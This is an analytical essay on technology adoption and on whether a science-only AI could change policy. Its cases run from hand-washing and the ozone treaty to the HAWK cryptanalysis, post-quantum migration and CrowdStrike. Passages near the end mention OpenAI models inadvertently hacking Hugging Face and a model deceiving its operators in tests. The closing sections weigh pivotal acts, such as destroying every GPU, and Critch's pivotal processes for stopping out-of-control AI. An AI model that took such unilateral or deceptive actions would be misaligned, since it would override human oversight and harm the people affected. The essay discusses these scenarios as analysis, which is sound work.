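The sociologist Everett Rogers developed the best-known scheme of this kind. In *Attributes of Innovations and Their Rate of Adoption*, a chapter of his book *Diffusion of Innovations*, he describes five attributes:

- **Relative advantage:** how much better people think the innovation is than what it replaces.
- **Compatibility:** how well it fits their values, experience and needs.
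- **Complexity:** how hard it seems to understand and use.
- **Trialability:** whether they can experiment with it on a small scale.
- **Observability:** whether other people can see the results.

Rogers reports that these attributes explain 49 to 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread, but much of the evidence comes from asking people about an innovation after they have decided whether to use it. Someone who has bought a product will probably say that it has advantages, so the answer may be a result of the decision. *Rogers' Innovation Adoption Attributes* (Kapoor, Dwivedi and Williams, 2014) reviewed 226 publications and found that 78% of the studies of relative advantage collected their data after people had decided. An earlier review of 75 studies, which Rogers cites, found weaker support for trialability and observability than for the other three attributes.

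Researchers in this tradition have also paid little attention to profitability. *Innovation Adoption Attributes* (2014), the same team's companion review of other attributes, found that none of 129 publications had used profitability as an attribute, although Griliches had shown its importance decades before.

The attributes describe what people perceive, which helps explain the puzzle of rehydration salts. The treatment's real advantage was enormous, but parents could not easily see it, and providers misjudged what parents wanted. Rogers says adoption also depends on promotion, social networks and how many people have to agree. American cities, for example, added fluoride to their water sooner when a mayor or city manager decided than when residents voted.

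*Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002) argues that people are slow to adopt preventive measures partly because the reward comes later. This applies to most safety technologies.

### Can engineers design for adoption?

Inventors can change these conditions by making a product cheaper, easier to use, or compatible with equipment people already own. Much of this work is ordinary engineering, such as giving a verified software library the same functions as the one it replaces. This is the main reply to the argument that the adoption gap makes a science-only AI weak.

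African health officials told the developers of the meningitis vaccine MenAfriVac that countries could not afford more than about 50 cents a dose, so the developers chose a manufacturing method and a manufacturer that could meet that price. The vaccine also turned out to withstand temperatures of up to 40°C for up to four days, so health workers could carry it to remote villages without the cold chain, the series of refrigerators and cool boxes that most vaccines need.

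People could give an AI a list of requirements like these, and it would search for a design that satisfied them. Requirements such as "less than 50 cents a dose and stable at 40°C for four days" contain almost no information about how people think, although the officials who asked for the low price had to know a lot about their governments.

BRAC designed its recipe around a similar list of constraints. Villagers had no standard spoons, and most could not read. Special measuring spoons would have been expensive and easy to lose, so the team settled on a fistful of sugar, a three-finger pinch of salt and a measure of water that villagers already used for milk and oil. An AI might have thought of this, but people still had to check that mothers could follow the recipe. Three-quarters made the drink properly, and only four in a thousand used a potentially unsafe amount of salt.

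However, people may write the wrong list. Engineers built a cheap incubator from car parts so that poor hospitals could repair it easily, and it won awards. But Steven Ringer, a doctor who advised the team, told Gawande that it was "in more museums than delivery rooms". Repairs had been a problem with earlier incubators, but nurses often did not notice when a baby was a few degrees too cold, so they saw no need to warm it, even by the free method of putting it against its mother's skin.

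A list written by Indian health care providers would have had a similar flaw. They might have asked for a treatment that patients liked better than rehydration salts, when patients already liked the salts. Wagner's team found the mistake by surveying households and sending actors to clinics. A science-only AI could not have found it from a chemical description of the problem, but it could have worked from a corrected list. It might have looked for, say, a mixture that also shortened the diarrhoea, so that parents could see it working.

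Persuading people to adopt a practice doesn't guarantee better outcomes either, since it helps only if the practice works in the conditions they face. Gawande helped to set up a trial in India in which coaches visited birth attendants and encouraged them to follow a checklist. In the results, published in 2017, coached attendants followed more of the recommended practices, but deaths and serious complications were about as common as in hospitals without coaches.

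### Safety technologies and private benefit

The table gives rough scores for some typical safety technologies. The last one is an imagined method of training AI.

| Technology | Adopter benefits | Shows quickly | No new infrastructure or permission | Cheap to try | No opponent able to block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages for new code | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
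| Verified library with the same functions as the old one | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Security patch | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Air filters in a rented building | Little | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Screening of DNA orders | Little | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training method that makes an AI safer but less capable | Little | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Like antisepsis and rehydration salts, most of these technologies do badly on two of the conditions and well on the rest. A company that installs a patch cannot tell whether it prevented an attack, and filters and screening mostly benefit people other than the adopter.

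Companies with most of the world's gene synthesis capacity screen orders anyway, perhaps because large firms want to protect their reputations. Adoption on that scale would be a great success for an anaesthetic, since every patient who receives it benefits. But screening protects people much less while some companies still don't do it.

Private benefit predicts a technology's spread better than technical merit does, because people deciding whether to adopt it usually weigh their own gains and costs. Hybrid corn is close to a natural experiment. Hybrids raised yields by about the same percentage everywhere, so technical merit hardly varied, but farmers adopted them faster where that improvement earned more money.

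A technology can also spread because it benefits the organisations that buy it, before anyone has established its merit. American hospitals had six CT scanners in 1973 and 1,471 in 1980, each costing more than half a million dollars. Rogers cites a congressional office's finding that this happened without formal, detailed proof that the scanners were safe and effective. Hospitals gained prestige from the scanners, and federal health programmes covered much of the cost by reimbursing patients' fees. Government attempts to slow the spread had no demonstrable effect.

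So making a safety technology twice as effective may achieve less than making it slightly profitable for whoever has to install it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, came partly from safety research, but AI developers adopted it quickly because it made chatbots more useful. In this method, people compare an AI's answers, and developers train the AI to give the kind people prefer. This teaches the AI what people approve of, so developers could not use the method on a science-only AI without giving it a model of humans.

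## Can a technical demonstration change policy by itself?

Safety technologies that don't benefit their installers financially spread widely only if a government requires them or a large organisation agrees to pay for them. Usually somebody has to persuade the government or organisation to do so. A demonstration, meaning here a result that anyone competent can check and that makes a risk or a remedy undeniable, might make that persuasion unnecessary. If officials act on such results without an advocate, a science-only AI could change policy while knowing nothing about people.

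### Why a result might replace an argument

The weight of an argument depends partly on who makes it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that her department's software has a serious flaw, and a consultant who sells replacements warns her that it does. If he would give this warning 90% of the time when the flaw was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, she should raise her estimate only to 14%. If her own staff instead run a test that always detects a real flaw and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is none, a positive result should raise her estimate from 10% to 92%, regardless of who suggested the test.

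But she may believe the flaw is real and still not fix it, if the fix costs too much or the harm would fall on someone else. The following cases differ a lot in how quickly belief led to action.

| Case | Result | Decision | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-washing in Vienna | 1847 | Hospitals adopt it widely, 1880s | Over 30 years |
| Ozone hole | May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months |
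| Remote takeover of a General Motors car | 2010 | Full fix, early 2015 | Nearly 5 years |
| Remote takeover of a Jeep | 21 July 2015 | Recall, 24 July 2015 | 3 days |
| Attack on the HAWK signature scheme | 28 July 2026 | Designers withdraw it, 29 July 2026 | 1 day |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography | Date secret | US warning, 2 December 2026 | Unknown |

The decisions also differ in size. Withdrawing a proposal is much easier than changing what every hospital does.

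### Hand-washing in Vienna

In 1846, 11.4% of mothers died in the First Clinic of Vienna's main maternity hospital, mostly of childbed fever. Doctors and medical students delivered the babies there. In the Second Clinic, where midwives delivered them, 2.8% of mothers died. Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in the First Clinic, suspected that doctors were carrying something on their hands from the corpses they dissected. In May 1847 he made everyone in the clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The clinic's death rate fell from 18.3% in April to 2.2% in June, and in 1848 the rate in both clinics was about 1.3%.

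Any hospital could have repeated Semmelweis's handwashing trial for the price of a basin and some chlorinated lime. Yet he lost his post in 1849, and most obstetricians elsewhere carried on as before. He did not publish a full account until 1861, so many doctors knew only second-hand versions. He also couldn't explain how traces too small to see could kill. Accepting his result meant accepting that doctors had killed their own patients. He later called his opponents murderers in open letters, which is unlikely to have won them over.

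Semmelweis might have done better if he had been more tactful and published sooner, but probably not by much, given how slowly Lister's antiseptic methods spread 20 years later. He got quick results only in his own clinic, where he could give orders.

### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed a large loss of ozone. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than 30%. NASA's satellite data confirmed the loss and showed it covered most of Antarctica.

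In September 1987, just over two years after the *Nature* paper, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The ozone hole surely made the public and politicians pay more attention, but the formal case for the protocol rested on the older theory. Governments had already agreed a framework treaty on ozone two months before the paper was published. Scientists had not yet established what caused the hole, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators deliberately left it out of their discussions for that reason.

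The clearest response to evidence came after the Montreal Protocol was signed. Research aircraft collected the decisive measurements over Antarctica around the time of the signing, and in March 1988 an international panel linked CFCs to ozone loss. Nine days later DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making them. In 1990 governments agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000.

DuPont had a commercial reason to be persuaded. In 1986 it had said that substitutes for CFCs could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. They would cost more than CFCs, so customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs remained legal. A worldwide ban meant DuPont could replace its CFC sales with sales of substitutes. It also helped that few companies made CFCs.

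Bringing in poorer countries took bargaining. China and India joined only after the richer members agreed in 1990 to a fund that would help pay for the change.

### Two car takeovers

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over a mobile network while the *Wired* journalist Andy Greenberg was driving it on a highway. Working from Miller's house, miles away, they disabled the Jeep's transmission. *Wired* published the story on 21 July. Three days later Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

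The three days understate how long the company had to prepare. Miller and Valasek had been sharing their findings with it for about nine months, and the company already had a software patch. The mobile network could also block the route they had used, which protected drivers who never installed the patch.

Five years earlier, researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, had done much the same thing, taking over a General Motors car remotely. They told the company in 2010 but did not name it in public. General Motors took nearly five years to protect all the affected cars, partly because it first had to develop a way to update them over the air. It was also under far less pressure than Fiat Chrysler.

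Miller and Valasek had learned from earlier work which objection the Jeep attack needed to answer. In 2013 they took over a Ford and a Toyota through a cable plugged into the dashboard, and Toyota replied that it was concentrating on attacks from outside the car. The Jeep attack removed that objection because it came from outside the car. A sceptic could have understood the 2013 work and still replied as Toyota did, so the researchers needed to know which doubt mattered to the people they wanted to persuade.

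On the day of the *Wired* story, two senators introduced a bill to set security standards for cars, but Congress never passed it.

### HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message or a software update. HAWK was a signature scheme meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers, which could break many of today's schemes if they become large enough. In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards for cryptography, kept HAWK as one of 14 candidates for a future standard.

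Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. The research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK the next day, the industry site PostQuantum.com reported.

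This is the closest of the six cases to a pure demonstration, because people could check the attack without trusting Anthropic or following the mathematics. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that anyone could run the attack code against a weakened version of HAWK and see within hours that it recovered the secret key.

On the same day, Anthropic announced a faster attack on a seven-round version of AES-128, a widely used cipher whose full version has ten rounds. Green considers this result harder to check. A machine-checked proof would help, but experts would still have to confirm that the theorem matched the claimed result.

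HAWK was also easy to withdraw. Nobody was using it, NIST had already approved other signature schemes, and the designers didn't need anyone's permission. If HAWK had been running in millions of devices, the same code would have started a long and expensive replacement.

### The secret weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the dates of the discoveries.

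By then the government had already given its own warning. On 2 December, NSA (2026) told operators of classified American systems, which it is responsible for protecting, to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. It advised them to list every place where they use older algorithms, and to start with hardware that is hard to update later. In a joint statement with two other agencies the same day, NSA said it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the faster move.

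Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and that it affected algorithms in current use, which he would not name (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). The prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment that the danger was serious but not imminent (The News International, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*, 2026).

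There is a good reason to hurry even without an immediate threat. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this problem:

x + y > z

Here x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the switch to new cryptography will take, and z is how many years remain before someone can break the old kind. If x = 10, y = 4 and z = 12, data sent in the last two years of the switch will become readable before its 10 years of secrecy are up. If a discovery reduces z to 8, even data sent today is at risk.

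#### Which timetables moved

The two companies made the largest definite change. Most official deadlines have not changed, partly because governments had recently brought some of them forward. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in the year moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

| Who | Date before the disclosure | Position in early December 2026 |
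|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner |
| New purchases for US national security systems | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged |
| US federal agencies | 2030 | Unchanged |
| NIST's ban on the older algorithms | After 2035 | NIST has promised an earlier timetable |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | 1 January 2031 | Unchanged |

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plans in October, with quantum-vulnerable cryptography to be disallowed after 2035 (EconoTimes, 2026). NIST had barely finished that timetable when, on 3 December, it urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition (NIST, 2026). Britain's NCSC called for urgent action but told organisations to follow its existing timelines. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026)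 gives the British date.

A new date does not by itself replace any cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA wants operators to remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites commonly use. Somebody has to find every place these methods are used, just as companies had to search for copies of Log4j.

#### Acting on a result that nobody outside could check

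On 30 November, two days before the American warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers found it interesting but impractical, and the NCSC advised organisations to keep to their timelines, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026). The published result, which anyone could check, had little effect on policy compared with the large effect of the secret one. That is sensible if the secret weaknesses are more serious, but the public had to trust that they were.

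The trust was reasonable because two rival companies had found weaknesses independently, the British agency vouched for the discovery, and eight large companies supported a change that will cost them money. Someone without access to the mathematics could conclude from this that the problem was real. But they would be judging people and their motives, which a demonstration is supposed to make unnecessary.

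Secrecy also left outsiders guessing about how serious the problem was. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves, the two main tools of web encryption, were affected, while a former NSA official said people were reading too much into the warnings. It also describes another specialist's attempt to deduce the broken algorithm from the NSA's list of recommendations. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Bitcoin fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies rose, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

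Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade that breaks important systems. Publishing the methods might have prevented some of the confusion, but it would also have helped attackers.

Cryptographers can sometimes prove that an attack works without revealing it. A sceptic creates a new pair of keys and publishes the public key, and the attacker sends back the secret one. This reveals which algorithm is weak, but not how to break it. The demonstration works only if the attacker can finish the attack. If a weakness cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years.

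#### Different policies from the same result

The discovery also led officials to consider restricting the research that produced it. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* carries a Reuters report that the NSA may require both security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and a first look at significant findings. Two unnamed sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request.

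OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI quote with approval, argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both sides accept that the weaknesses are real, but they disagree about whether secrecy gains defenders more time than it loses them. Further proof of the weaknesses would not settle that disagreement.

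### Do demonstrations of AI risk change minds?

There is much less evidence about demonstrations that AI itself is dangerous. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi studied a fairly similar question in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in *PNAS* in 2025. Participants who saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more concerned about catastrophe, though people remained more worried about immediate harms. This suggests that opinions can change, but the participants saw claims rather than a demonstration, and they were members of the public rather than officials who would have to bear the consequences of a decision.

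A real incident in July 2026 came closer to a demonstration when OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this and other breaches prompted some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI. Because these calls were renewed, at least some probably came from people who already wanted curbs, so they are weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

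Sceptics can object that a staged test is artificial, as Toyota did in 2013. They can say the same of a laboratory exercise in which a model deceives its operators. Researchers can respond by making the test more realistic, but the most convincing test of a dangerous ability may be too dangerous to run. HAWK's attackers could use a weakened version because cryptographers know how the difficulty of an attack grows with the size of the key. Nobody has a comparable formula for using tests on a weaker AI to predict how a more capable one will behave.

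### What the result needed from people

Ease of checking explains surprisingly little about how fast people acted.

| Case | Could outsiders check the result? | Was a remedy ready? | Who had to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-washing | Yes | Yes | Doctors everywhere |
| Ozone | Yes | Nearly | Governments and a few producers |
| General Motors | Only the company and a few officials knew which car | No | One company |
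| Jeep | Partly, at first | Yes | One company |
| HAWK | Yes | Yes, other schemes | Its designers |
| Current cryptography | No | Yes | A few agencies, then thousands of organisations |

In the two fastest decisions, a remedy was ready and one small group could act alone. Hand-washing was an excellent remedy, but a whole profession had to agree to it. General Motors could decide alone but had no quick way to update its cars. Six well-known cases can suggest which factors matter, but they can't show how much each one matters.

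A science-only AI could in principle supply a fix along with the result, such as finding the flaw in a car's software and writing the patch, or showing that a gas destroys ozone and designing a substitute. A patch delivered with the first demonstration would have helped General Motors more than a second demonstration. An AI could also try to make the result easy to check, for instance by providing code that anyone can run.

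People would still have to choose the audience and the timing. Miller and Valasek put a journalist behind the wheel, while the companies in December went to the government. Revealing a flaw before the patch is ready helps criminals, and waiting too long leaves everyone exposed. A system that knew nothing about criminals, investors or officials could not weigh these dangers. But this work took two researchers and a journalist in the Jeep case, and a limited number of staff at companies and agencies in December. Work on that scale need not take years, even without an AI's help.

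A proposal may be harder to supply. In December officials could tell people to switch to standards that NIST had finished in 2024. If an AI produced undeniable proof tomorrow that the next generation of models would be uncontrollable, officials would have no replacement to recommend. They would have to choose among a pause, new restrictions on developers and more research, and then get competing companies and countries to accept that choice.

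## Can a few actors deploy a fix for everyone?

Getting many organisations to agree is often the slowest part of downstream work, so involving fewer of them can shorten it. A fix can reach people by three routes. In broad adoption, each user or organisation decides for itself, as farmers did with hybrid corn. In concentrated deployment, a few actors change a default setting they control for millions of people, who don't have to decide anything. Firefox's users got verified cryptography this way. In unilateral action, one actor imposes a result on people who haven't agreed to it and may object.

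The boundaries are blurred. Someone who installs a browser has accepted automatic updates in general, but has not agreed to any particular one.

### How browsers changed the web's encryption

When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, key agreement gives the two computers a shared secret for encrypting what they send, and authentication lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. A large quantum computer could defeat the usual methods for both. Key agreement is more urgent because adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic that such a computer could later decrypt, whereas they can't forge a website's identity until they have one.

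Google first tested post-quantum key agreement in its Chrome browser in 2016. In 2018 it ran a larger test with Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that a small but significant share of connections broke because the new keys were so big that the browser's first message no longer fitted into one network packet. The rules had always allowed longer messages, but some equipment had never had to handle one. Chrome's team contacted the manufacturers. Cloudflare thinks the switch to post-quantum key agreement would probably have started five years earlier without these faults.

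Adoption was fast once most of the faults were resolved. Chrome turned on post-quantum key agreement by default for desktop computers in March 2024, Firefox did so that November, and Apple began in October 2025. By the end of that month, 19 months after Chrome's change, more than half of human traffic to Cloudflare used it. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) gives the latest share for visitors, and *Automatic Key Exchange*, by Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, gives the latest share for the servers behind Cloudflare, which hold the websites.

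| | 2023 or early 2024 | October 2025 | Latest figure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors' connections with post-quantum key agreement | 1.8% | Just over 50% | 73% |
| Servers behind Cloudflare that support it | 0.5% | 3.7% | 12.8% |
| Public websites with post-quantum authentication | None | None | Pilots only |

The first row counts connections and the second counts servers, so the two levels are not directly comparable, but visitors clearly adopted the new method much sooner. A few browser makers could switch visitors over without waiting for the websites, because a connection falls back to the older method if either side lacks the new one. The servers belong to a huge number of owners, and Cloudflare explains their slower progress by saying that "many more people have to do something".

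In 2026 Cloudflare began doing part of that work for them. Its system makes a few trial connections to each server and chooses the strongest method that works. It then tries that method on a small share of traffic and goes back to the old one if problems increase. About a third of the first million or so domains now have post-quantum connections to their servers. Their owners didn't have to configure anything, but someone had already installed software that supports the new method, and Cloudflare cannot upgrade a server without it.

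Authentication is harder to change because more people have to agree. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certification authority. The authorities need new hardware and audits before they can sign post-quantum certificates, and browser makers have to decide whether to trust them. Most websites will also need two certificates for a while, one for new browsers and one for old. Engineers took almost a year to settle two details of the new certificates. One was the format for storing private keys. Nearly everyone agreed on the technically best format, but some companies had already made keys that didn't fit it.

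On 3 December 2026, the day after the American government warned about weaknesses in current cryptography, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027. It aims to be ready to issue new certificates by the end of March, but GeekRadar points out that it still needs approval before Chrome will trust them.

A science-only AI could have helped with some of this. Post-quantum signatures are much larger than the old ones, which slows connections. Cloudflare's 2025 review names a better signature scheme as the one invention its author would wish for, and finding one is a mathematical problem. But NIST began looking for more signature schemes in 2022, and Cloudflare doubts NIST will standardise any of them before 2028.

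Even when a few organisations can deploy a fix for everyone, they still have to change their own systems. Cloudflare's biggest job was upgrading the connections within its own network. In 2023 it asked all its engineering teams to stop what they were doing and check their products, and two years later some connections still used the old method.

### When one mistake reaches everyone

When a few actors can deploy a fix to everyone, they can spread a mistake just as quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Windows computers that ran its software. The update contained 21 input fields where the software expected 20, and the mismatch caused a memory error that crashed the computers.

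CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts this at less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of the affected machines belonged to organisations that run critical services. The failure grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut people off from health care and banking (Insurance Journal, 2024). Repairs began by hand, and it took ten days to get about 99% of the machines back online.

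CrowdStrike already had a safer procedure for larger software releases. It tried them on its own computers, then on those of early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update was a different type, used to respond quickly to new kinds of attack. The company has since added stages to the rollout of these updates and given customers more control over them.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and waited for problems, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging an update this way delays it for most machines, which matters if attackers are already at work. Staging also helps only when failures appear quickly, because a defect that took a month to cause trouble would pass through every stage of a one-week rollout.

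### Cleaning other people's computers

Police have sometimes fixed computers whose owners did nothing. In early 2021 hackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program for running email servers, to install web shells, which let them get back in later. Owners cleaned thousands of computers, but hundreds of web shells remained. Hunton's *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* (2021) explains that the FBI sent a command through each remaining web shell that made the server delete only that web shell.

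The FBI had a search warrant but did not tell the owners beforehand. Alston & Bird's *U.S. Takes Unprecedented Action to Disrupt State-Sponsored Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange* calls this an apparently novel approach. The operation was only a partial fix, because the FBI did not patch the servers or remove any hackers who had moved further into the owners' networks.

The FBI later used a similar method against PlugX, spying software that hackers working for the Chinese government had been spreading since at least 2014. The French security company Sekoia.io had found a command that made infected computers delete it. The FBI tested the command to make sure it did no damage. It then removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department, under nine warrants, the last of which expired in January 2025. Most owners did not know their computers were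 infected, and the FBI arranged for their internet providers to tell them.

These operations avoided serious controversy partly because the FBI did so little. It deleted software that no owner would want to keep. Installing patches as well would have risked breaking the computers it was trying to protect. The technical work was fairly simple, and the plan had legitimacy because a judge had approved it and Americans already accepted the courts' authority. An inventor who wanted to impose a fix on several countries would have no comparable court to authorize it.

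### Cooling the planet

Sulphate particles high in the atmosphere reflect sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two, and aircraft could produce the same effect by releasing sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a programme to halve the rate of warming would cost about $3.5 billion to develop and an average of $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years. Dozens of governments and a few individuals could afford that.

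The cooling would affect everyone, though not equally, and it could change rainfall in some regions. If a large programme stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return within years. The country that wanted the most cooling could set the temperature for all the others.

So far, private attempts have been tiny. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide, without asking the government. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024 and Florida in 2025. Even research has met resistance. In 2021 Harvard scientists called off a test flight in Sweden after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in northern Europe, although the flight would not have released any particles.

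Low cost has therefore not been enough to make anyone act alone on a large scale. Smith and Wagner also doubt that a country could keep a programme secret, because it would need thousands of flights a year by airliner-sized aircraft. Other governments would have plenty of time to respond with sanctions or force.

### The unilateralist's curse

Cheap, powerful technology creates a further problem even if everyone who has it means well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called it the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose an action would do more harm than good, and ten actors are each able to take it alone. Each studies the question honestly and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the action is good. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

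1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, so a 5% error rate turns into a 40% chance of harm. The chance grows with the number of actors and falls if at least two must agree before anyone acts.

| Actors | Harmful action goes ahead if one is enough | If two have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |

If a majority of the ten had to agree, the chance would be about three in a million. But real mistakes are rarely independent. If all ten actors relied on the same flawed study, they would probably all make the same mistake, and a vote would give much less protection.

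Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that someone in this position should treat other people's restraint as evidence against acting. If nine well-informed actors have considered the same action and declined, a tenth who wants to act has probably overlooked something. The FBI faces a similar check, since a judge has to approve its warrants.

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem. If ten bodies can each veto a good action and each has a 5% chance of doing so by mistake, there is a 40% chance that at least one blocks it.

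### Pivotal acts

The pivotal act is the most extreme form of unilateral action that AI safety researchers discuss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described one in a 2021 conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo. He expected the period when only a few actors had dangerously capable AI to last between three months and two years, even in the best case. After that, he thought, so many would have it that one of them would destroy the world, unless somebody had used an early system to prevent this.

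Yudkowsky's example in his conversation with Ngo was to build microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip developers use to train AI. The example shows how much power a pivotal act would need, and he could tell anyone it outraged that he did not intend anyone to carry it out. He had a different act in mind that would be easier to make safe, but he didn't name it. He added that no act strong enough to work was inside the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable policies.

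Yudkowsky preferred an act that needed only engineering. When Ngo suggested using AI to speed up safety research, he replied that this would seem to require an AI to write AI code and "model human psychology in tremendous detail", which he considered even more dangerous than designing microscopic machines. He said he would be extremely interested in any way to save the world with an AI that only proved theorems, as long as nobody had to explain the theorems to people. Such an act would suit a science-only AI well because it would require almost no persuasion.

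Such an act is hard to find. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes the original 2015 definition, which covers only actions that "make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is deliberately strict so that researchers can't call their work pivotal merely because it helps. A perfect theorem prover fails the test because it would be one of many contributions to mathematical progress. A machine that copied human researchers into computers might pass, because the copies could do decades or centuries of safety research that nobody else could do in time. But that machine would be a strange product for an AI that is supposed to know nothing about people, because it would contain whole human minds.

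A pivotal act also could not have a staged rollout like Cloudflare's. Melting 1% of the world's GPUs as a trial would warn the owners of the rest. Yudkowsky himself thinks the greatest danger comes from tasks that people must get right on the first attempt.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason both for and against a pivotal act. If ten developers can each build a dangerous AI, one that wrongly believes its system is safe is enough to cause a catastrophe, which is a good reason to want somebody to stop them. But the same risk arises if ten developers can each carry out a pivotal act, because one of them may wrongly believe that its plan will work.

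### Pivotal processes

Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak act would be enough, because the ability to stop every other AI project is itself dangerous. He concludes that no single institution should try. If one laboratory planned to burn everyone else's GPUs, the others would fear it and race to carry out their own plans first. The laboratory would also need staff willing to destroy other companies' property and ignore national borders. Its managers would then have to worry that one of those employees might steal the AI and use it against them.

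Critch proposes a pivotal process instead, in which many institutions each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system". Computers everywhere would become much more secure, and a network of devices would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running an out-of-control AI. Imposing this system would be a pivotal act if one institution did it alone, but if several states and companies each designed, approved and installed parts of it, they could introduce it gradually and nobody would have reason to fear a sudden takeover. Critch argues that attempting this would be safer and more practical than a pivotal act, though he does not claim that people would manage the coordination.

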